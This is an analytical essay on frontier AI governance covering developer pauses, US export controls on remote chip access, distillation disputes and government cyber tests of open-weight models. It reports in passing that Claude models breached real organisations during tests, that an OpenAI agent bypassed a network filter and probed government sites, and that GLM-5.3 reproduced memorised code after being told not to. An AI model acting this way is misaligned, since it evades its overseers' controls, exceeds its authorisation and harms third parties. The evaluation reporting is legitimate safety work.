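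Anthropic's models breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The company stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

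On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government sites (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, September 2026). OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

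No law required OpenAI to shelve the model, and it did so while Chinese models were handling nearly half of OpenRouter's traffic. Fear of being undercut therefore doesn't always stop a developer from pausing. But these pauses followed incidents, and an agent that attacks other companies exposes its developer to lawsuits and investigations. A developer might get no such warning about a model that could help someone make a pathogen. OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between two of its pauses.

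Developers seem more willing to slow down if their rivals do too. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace of AI development, and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026).

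### Does relaxing the rules make a country safer?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri argues that a country that relaxes its rules to keep up with a rival will end up less safe. He calls this policy the Regulation Sacrifice. It makes sense only if a faster developer gains a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers enough to matter in the race, and reaching the frontier first adds more security than a hurried release takes away. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are false.

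There is good evidence that leads in AI are short. Between January 2024 and February 2025, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent to 1.7 percent in a ranking based on users' votes. American companies had about ten times the computing infrastructure and far more private investment, but ideas spread through published research, open models and researchers who changed jobs.

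But a near-tie in users' votes can hide a larger gap in difficult work. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation still put Chinese models about eight months behind, according to The Decoder. Rapid catching-up is also a problem for supporters of regulation. If a rival can reach the same capability within months, a safety rule that binds only domestic developers delays its appearance without safeguards by only a few months.

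The case against the second assumption relies heavily on evidence from other industries, and some of it is weak. Abiri notes that British financial companies that completed testing in a regulator's trial scheme raised 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but companies able to complete it may have been more promising to begin with. He presents a survey of investors as early data from AI-specific regulation, but the survey was about digital assets. He also notes that the US Food and Drug Administration cut its median review time for new drugs from 26.6 months to 9.9, but for an AI developer, even a 9.9-month review would last longer than the eight-month American lead.

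Abiri concedes that badly designed rules do harm. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. The low cost estimates for current AI rules support his argument better than his analogies do.

His third point, about security, is the strongest. A country that relaxes its rules takes on the risk of accidents and misuse from its own models, and a rival can steal or copy those models. As an example, he says the weights of Meta's Llama 3 leaked within days, but Meta published those weights itself. The article he cites is about the 2023 leak of the original LLaMA, which still shows how quickly a developer can lose control of a model.

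In the ten-jurisdiction example, the total risk of a catastrophe was 1.9 percent a year when nine jurisdictions complied and the tenth did not. If one of the nine drops the rule to keep up with the tenth, its own risk rises from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, and the total rises to 2.8 percent. To bring the total back down to 1.9 percent, the lead it gains would have to cut the tenth's risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and it is hard to see how a lead would make a foreign laboratory that much safer.

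This calculation counts only catastrophes caused by AI, so it leaves out the risk of military defeat. A government that fears defeat more than an accident might accept the extra risk. Abiri replies that competition between great powers is most stable under transparent rules. That is a good reason to negotiate, but it doesn't help a government decide what to do while its rival refuses.

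## How is frontier capability built offshore?

Lax rules are only useful to a frontier developer if it can get enough chips to train a model under them. Few jurisdictions have that many, but a developer can import chips, rent them in a third country, or learn from a model somebody else has trained. The best evidence on how developers do this comes from Chinese companies, which have faced American export controls on advanced chips since October 2022. They were trying to get computing power, not to escape safety rules, but a developer that did want to escape those rules would need computing power too.

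### Why chips are the easiest input to withhold

Building a frontier model takes ideas, data, skilled people and chips. Ideas spread quickly between laboratories, and copying a dataset costs almost nothing. Chips are harder to get because a developer may need 50,000 of them and can't copy them. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and very few factories can make them.

A developer that loses access to new chips falls behind even if it keeps its old ones. Nvidia's B300, for example, has about 3.4 times the rated performance of its older H100, according to figures in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

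Under the foreign direct product rule, American export law covers advanced chips made abroad with American technology, even if they never enter the United States. They stay covered after someone builds them into a foreign server, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. By the autumn of 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). They also needed one for any destination if the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in Macau or in one of the 22 countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls all of these places restricted countries.

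### Renting, subsidiaries and diversion

Renting chips remotely was the simplest way around the controls. As demand for chips fell in China, it rose in nearby countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers, according to National Law Review.

In *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 ChinaTalk podcast, the analyst Dylan Patel said Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed much of it to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and to other Chinese companies. Another guest, Jimmy Goodrich, described a large Nvidia cluster across the street from a data centre run by the Chinese company GDS. Their proximity suggests, but doesn't prove, that GDS's customers used the cluster. Patel's estimate also doesn't show how much of the capacity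 was used to train frontier models, since ByteDance needs chips to recommend videos too.

Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents the computing power it uses for training and prefers overseas providers, a person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters. The Reuters report, dated 26 November 2026, appears in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers do.

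A Chinese company can also act through a subsidiary. If chip controls depended only on a shipment's destination, a subsidiary in Singapore could buy chips that its parent in Beijing could not. American rules closed this route on paper by also covering buyers based on their ultimate parent, but it became unclear whether those rules still applied after May 2025, when the Trump administration stopped enforcing a broader set of chip controls. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) confirmed that the parent test had never been suspended, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes.

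A subsidiary could instead buy AI services. An American developer that sells model access to a Singapore company may be serving that company's Chinese parent, which then depends on the developer to keep the account open.

Diversion means obtaining chips for a permitted use and then moving them, or handing control of them, to a restricted company. It is illegal, so public evidence is patchy. The best-known affair concerns Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the US government wanted to put Megaspeed on a special entity list. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* says members of the Trump administration disagreed about how to handle the company.

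In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy with links to Megaspeed. The New York Times reported that American authorities believed Chinese intelligence had recruited the woman, and China rejects the report. None of this shows that Megaspeed diverted any chips. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, said the controversy drove the new American rule on renting, which came out days later. The controversy may have affected the timing, but lawyers had long been waiting for the rule.

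### Distillation and the dispute over Kimi K3

Distilling a stronger model lets a developer get more capability from the chips it has. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI said it had disrupted an effort to extract the model reasoning it hides from users, and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

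These allegations come from competitors of the accused companies. Anthropic and OpenAI can see their own traffic, so they are well placed to detect unusual use, but outsiders can't check how they identified who was behind it.

The accusations have added to suspicion about Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Moonshot denies that distillation produced the model's gains and told National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper, that they came from original changes to the architecture. Neither The Business Times nor VOA cites an independent finding that confirms or refutes this.

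Both sides could be partly right, because a developer can change a model's architecture and also train it on another model's answers. Anthropic's figure of 200 million exchanges doesn't settle the dispute, because it covers several developers and the reports don't show how much of it was Moonshot's, how much came before July, or whether any of it went into K3. Moonshot's denial also doesn't address where it trained the model. The source who described the company's preference for overseas providers was talking about its operations in general.

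### The American rule on remote access

For years BIS had told cloud companies that renting out computing power was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes its reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not say whether a chip that a Chinese company rented was "for" that company.

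In May 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned suppliers that training AI models abroad for Chinese companies could be a sign of weapons or military intelligence work, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial renting of computing power.

BIS changed its position with an interim final rule, which takes effect before public comment. The rule became public on 16 November 2026 and took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it. In a press release dated 15 November, BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It adds that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, an unusual remark that WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement between agencies.

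#### The threshold

A supplier now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre outside the United States that gives restricted companies access to a large amount of computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a restricted country. Knowing includes being aware of a high probability that the chips are going to such a data centre.

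The rule sets the limit at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The limit divided by 15,832 is 757.96, so 758 H100s are enough to exceed it. National Law Review does the same calculation for other hardware.

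| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This is why news reports give different figures for the limit. The Vanguard USA puts it at about 750 chips and VOA at about 330 because they are counting different chips.

The limit is far below what a frontier developer needs. At 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, 757 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Even a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, Epoch AI's rough estimate for the largest Chinese training runs, would take about two years. A developer could still use that many chips for experiments, refining an existing model, or serving customers.

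Restricted companies that use the same data centre share the limit. The limit also applies across linked data centres, meaning sites that operate as one by sharing resources and workloads, even if the link is only digital. This matters for large training runs because their chips must exchange results constantly.

#### Who needs a licence, and when

The duty continues after the sale. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that if a data centre first serves local customers and later gives a restricted company more access than is permitted, the change of use counts as a new transfer that needs a licence. This applies even if the operator had no part in the original import.

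The licence requirement also covers intermediaries that use rented chips to train or supply models for restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). An American developer that runs its model in a Singapore data centre and sells access to a Chinese company's local subsidiary would therefore seem to need a licence once the capacity passes the limit. It wouldn't need one to serve the same subsidiary from Virginia, because chips in an American data centre have not been exported. National Law Review points out that the rule therefore also leaves Chinese companies free to rent chips inside the United States.

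One exception covers systems that only recommend products or content to users, such as those of online shops and social media companies. The supplier must report these arrangements to BIS. BIS will consider all other applications case by case.

#### Checking the customer's customers

A chip seller usually knows which company runs a data centre, but not who rents space in it. Under the rule, BIS expects the seller to obtain evidence of the data centre's own checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.

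That presumption puts much of the enforcement on suppliers. BIS can't inspect every data centre, but Nvidia and server makers can refuse to ship.

#### Five countries, and those that might follow

Because of the risk of diversion, exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. They don't need one if the recipient has an American headquarters or ultimate parent and the supplier reports each month on the products, quantities and parties involved.

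BIS can add more countries. According to The Vanguard USA, it will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and could respond by restricting imports or blacklisting companies on the Entity List. The week before the rule came out, Malaysia said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

Power figures alone would not reveal every breach. The 758 H100s that exceed the limit fit into 95 servers, which together draw about 1 megawatt at roughly 10 kilowatts each. In 2025 BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts.

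#### The 90-day transition

Data centres that already gave restricted companies more than the permitted amount must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. BIS confirmed the deadline of 17 February 2027 in guidance issued on 1 December, according to VOA. Chips already in transit when the rule took effect could still be delivered under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

#### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

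The new rule formally rescinds BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but left it in place for another eighteen months.

The Diffusion Rule would have sorted countries into tiers and required licences for chips almost everywhere, with quotas for many countries. It would have allowed small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, without a licence. The new limit is less than half of that, but it applies only to access by restricted companies, so it does not affect most of the world's data centres unless they have large Chinese customers.

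Two of the abandoned provisions would have affected American developers who wanted to build abroad. One controlled the export of closed models' weights, and the other limited where approved data centre companies could place their AI computing power. The new rule has no equivalent of either.

### Does BIS have the power to do this?

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control goods, software and technology that leave the country. Renting out a chip sends none of these to the customer, as BIS used to say. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would explicitly extend the 2018 law to cloud services. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when the rule came out. WilmerHale thinks this history makes it unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

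BIS designed the rule so that, formally, it licenses the movement of chips to certain data centres. Renting matters only because of what the supplier knows about the chips' future use. This approach works quite well for new shipments. Treating a later change of use as a "transfer" is harder to justify, and the 90-day deadline is the hardest part to defend, because it applies to data centres where no chip has moved and no use has changed. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't specify which prohibition a licence would lift in that case.

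BIS also claims that some past rentals were already illegal. It reads the 2023 rule as covering any data centre where a restricted company remotely used more than half of the computing power, and says companies that broke the rule should now report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable". A company that relied on the older guidance about cloud services would have a reasonable complaint.

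Congress could settle much of this. On 12 November three House committee chairmen asked for the Remote Access Security Act and three other technology export bills to be added to the annual defence bill, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China's remote access*.

### Gulf data centres on American terms

Gulf countries have the money and energy for large data centres, but they depend on American chips. Exporters needed a licence for most of the Middle East even before the Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the new rule requires a licence for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception when only certain pre-approved entities take part.

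A data centre in Abu Dhabi is outside American territory, but the US government can still decide who receives the chips, and the limit on restricted companies applies there as everywhere else. A Chinese developer would gain little by moving its training from Malaysia to the Gulf unless the move came with a licence.

The Gulf is a more realistic alternative for an American developer. If a pre-approved host had the chips, the remote-access rule would not require the developer to test the model it trained there or protect it to any particular standard. Rules tied to sales, such as the EU's, would still apply, but a rule tied to training inside the United States would not.

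### Early signs of an effect

Two people told Reuters that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. The delay is not yet evidence that the rule works, because the rule had been in force for a week when Reuters published its report, and data centres serving Chinese companies had until February to get a licence. One of the two people attributed the delay partly to better defences against distillation. The same person expected the rule to push the release from the end of the year into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

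Moonshot has more to lose. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so its next major model might have been due around January 2027. The person with knowledge of its operations said K4 could slip to mid-2027, and that the usual six months between releases could become twelve or more if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing power. Both estimates come from this one anonymous source. The rule allows licences, so a complete cut-off is the worst case.

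Suppliers may react sooner than developers. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on other outlets, cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia told its partners to stop delivering servers to four Southeast Asian countries. The article also says Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. If these second-hand reports are right, the rule was having an effect before BIS had refused any licence.

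Defences against distillation and limits on chips affect different stages of model development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation slows post-training, and therefore the smaller releases between flagship models, while losing rented chips would mainly affect the large pre-training runs. Neither measure is fully effective. According to GSMinfo, Moonshot turned to Google's and Meta's systems for distillation when OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to use. One American company's defences achieve less if a competitor's model can supply similar answers.

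Moonshot has also stepped up its efforts to rent computing power in Europe. But the rule applies worldwide, so a European host with more than 12 million TPP of American chips for Chinese customers needs a licence, just as a Malaysian one does. Renting there would still help if European hosts were slower to check their customers, or if BIS were more willing to license them.

Chinese chips are the more serious substitute. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors, and Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. But Triolo says China's industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training. The person who spoke about Moonshot said the capacity in China could not make up for what Moonshot would lose abroad. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

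Developers can also manage with fewer chips by designing more efficient models. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times its size. Independent tests would have to confirm that, but a shortage of chips gives developers good reason to look for such designs.

For now, it seems plausible that the developers most dependent on rented chips would be delayed by several months, but not that Chinese frontier development would end.

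### Policing for advantage rather than safety

BIS wrote the remote-access rule to apply according to where a company's parent has its headquarters, not how safely the company develops AI. BIS does cite dangers that a safety regulator would recognise. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS fears that advanced computing could speed up the development of weapons of mass destruction, help attackers strike critical infrastructure, and upset the military balance. But if a Canadian and a Chinese developer each wanted to rent 20,000 chips in Norway, the Canadian developer could train a model without testing it for anything, and the data centre would need a licence to serve the Chinese developer even if that developer were careful.

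American policy on selling chips to China also fits the aim of staying ahead better than the aim of safety. In January 2026 BIS (2026) began considering licence applications for chips up to roughly the level of the H200 case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, citing the need to maintain American technological superiority. A Chinese company might therefore get permission to import H200s, even though a data centre in Malaysia needs a licence to rent 758 of them to that company. Being more relaxed about chips inside China would make little sense if the models themselves were the concern, because American officials can see less of what chips are used for there.

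China's foreign ministry said the United States was "overstretching the concept of national security" and had violated understandings between the two countries. It promised countermeasures. The two governments had agreed to a dialogue on AI less than two months earlier. If one side sees a control as an attempt to hold it back, the two may find it harder to agree on safety rules for both. China's draft limits on exporting AI technology might have the same effect.

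Still, the rule suggests what policing offshore development for safety reasons would require. A government would need a supplier it can give orders to, a unit for measuring computing power, and reliable information about who owns the companies that rent it. It would also need hosts to keep records, and a policy for those that refuse. It would have to revise the limit regularly, since the number of Nvidia chips allowed has already dropped from 757 H100s to 222 B300s.

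BIS can enforce its rule by asking who the customer is. A safety regulator would also need to know what the customer is using the chips for. To find out whether someone was training a model that could help make a pathogen, the regulator would have to ask the customer about the training run and have some way to check the answer.

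## What happens when a capable model is released for download from outside the rules?

Nobody can check who runs a model once its developer has posted it for download, although a data centre operator can check who rents its chips. A model can reach that point quickly. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, offered it at first only as a hosted service, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. British and American government testers examined its capabilities between those dates.

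### The tests of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it one of the largest open-weight models so far, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model and published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They looked only at cyberattacks, and could run only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

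One of these was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each one, the model is given a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes sixteen markers of progress, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. The score is the share of these markers the model reaches across all tasks.

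K3 scored 32.2 percent, compared with 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model before it, and an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the leading models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The other test was a simulated attack on a company network with about twenty machines. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten tries. Four closed models had done so before, and the best two succeeded in six and seven tries out of ten.

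K3 succeeded once in ten tries, which is consistent with a true success rate of anything from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. If the rate were 10 percent, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 65 percent chance of at least one success. Real attackers can't always retry freely, because a failed attempt may alert the victim. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately built a route through it. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

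K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the filters on the American models to measure their full capability, but the public versions have those filters on. The scores therefore overstate K3's disadvantage for a criminal, because the public versions of the stronger models often refuse or block requests that K3 helps with.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the private security company Irregular, also found K3 more dependable than earlier open-weight models in long attacks. K3 kept track of what it had already achieved and recovered better from failed approaches. In vulnerability research, it found relevant leads but did not turn them into a proven attack.

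Neither government had the power to delay the release, whatever its testers found. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot released the weights as promised, under a restrictive licence. TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* adds that Moonshot published a technical report. Moonshot could enforce its licence against a company that builds K3 into a product, but hardly against a criminal gang it hasn't identified.

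### What GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 refused

CAISI had looked more closely at safeguards in its assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. Its testers downloaded the weights and ran the model on their own servers. They gave it 30 openly malicious requests, and it refused most of them, even when the testers used well-known tricks for getting around refusals. It also withstood every publicly available attack meant to hijack it while it worked as an agent.

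GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI asked it to build exploits in ten ExploitBench tasks without saying that the purpose was malicious. A security researcher would phrase the request the same way, so any developer would find it hard to refuse attackers without also refusing researchers. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, so the answers may have been wrong.

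*An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) reached a similar result for an earlier Moonshot model, which the company had released in January without publishing a safety evaluation. K2.5 knew about as much about dual-use subjects as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which were only a month or two older, but it refused far fewer requests related to chemical, biological and similar weapons. It was competitive in cyberattacks but did not seem able to find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own as well as frontier models could.

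### Measuring the capability lag

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind closed models on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. To measure the lag, AISI finds the earliest closed model with about the same results as the open-weight model and counts the months between their release dates. On 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated network attack, it only matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it.

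CAISI combines many benchmarks into one score by a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the observed results, even when models took different tests. CAISI then sets the scale so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model has a 50 percent chance on a task, a model 400 points above it has odds of 10 to 1, or about a 91 percent chance.

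| Open-weight models | Tester and subject | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
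| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, cyber | Leading US systems | About 4 months |
| Leading open-weight models | Epoch AI, general capability | Varies | About 4 months |

The differences come partly from the subject. A model can know a lot and still get stuck in a long attack, and AISI couldn't tell whether models got stuck because they lacked hacking skill or because they planned poorly. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse in the network attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier. So the range of 4 to 7 months fits the best open-weight model better than the runner-up.

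Public benchmarks can also make the lag look too short, because their questions and answers may be in the training data. GLM-5.2 came close to the best American models in mathematics and general science, but on a private test of rewriting programs in another language it scored 41.7 percent, against 80.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 78 percent for GPT-5.5. CAISI's May 2026 estimate that Chinese models lag by eight months was also longer than most of the figures in the table. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

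Even a correct estimate of the lag can mislead when the best closed models improve in jumps. Suppose the best closed model reached 1,100 points in February and 1,500 in April. An open-weight model that reaches 1,100 in June is four months behind by this method. But if open-weight models gain 50 points a month, they will reach 1,500 the following February, ten months after the closed model did.

### A forecast for Claude Mythos Preview

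The lag was worth testing as a forecast because capability had just jumped. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated network attack. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders. If open-weight models stayed 4 to 7 months behind, a downloadable model of similar ability could be expected between August and November. AISI warned that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

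K3 completed the same attack in July, earlier than forecast, but did not match Mythos Preview. In AISI's April tests, Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten tries and reached step 22 on average.

A stronger candidate is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. Anthropic's researchers then compared it with their own model, Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). The difference of six could easily be due to chance.

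Anthropic competes with Z.ai and favours keeping such models under control, so it had an interest in showing that GLM-5.3 was dangerous. Government testers, who have no product to sell, reached compatible results. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in its own tests, published on 30 October, that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports.

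Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The company's own benchmark results appear in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The next table compares them with the government scores.

| Model | Weights public? | ExploitBench score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
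| GLM-5.2 | Yes | 21.4% and 24.4% | CAISI; UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 32.2% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Yes | 54.4% | IT之家 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes | 74.7% | IT之家 |
| Leading US models in July | No | 76.2% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 91.0% | IT之家 |
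| GPT-6 Astra | No | 100% | IT之家 |

Testers set the benchmark up in different ways, and GLM-5.2's score changed by three points between two government assessments, so small differences mean little. But GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview's score by about the end of August, and K3.1 Pro was well above that score by early November, if Moonshot's figure is right. The downloadable equivalent therefore arrived on time for exploit development. The evidence from the network attack is weaker because it rests on a single completion by K3.

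Two findings from Irregular are reasons for some caution. GLM-5.3 completed three of its 13 attack scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) also reports that, in separate tests, the model reproduced code from memory after Irregular had told it not to, so it may do better on published vulnerabilities than on new ones. But Anthropic's researchers also used it to find previously unknown flaws in a browser and in device drivers, which it can't have remembered.

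A rule that kept Mythos Preview's abilities behind safeguards in the United States would have given defenders about five months before a similar model appeared for download. During part of that time, Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). But patches for hospital equipment or factory controllers can take longer than five months to write and install.

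### Which safeguards survive a download

Most safeguards depend on the developer running the model, so they end when somebody else runs it.

| Safeguard | On the developer's service | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Cover every user | Exist only if the person running the copy adds them |
| Monitoring and account bans | Possible | Impossible for the developer |
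| Repairs to weak safeguards | Reach every user at once | Reach only those who install a new version |
| Trained refusals | Work unless a user gets around them | Come with the weights but are removable |
| Gaps in dangerous knowledge | Persist | Persist, unless someone fills them |
| Withdrawal of the model | Possible within hours | Impossible |

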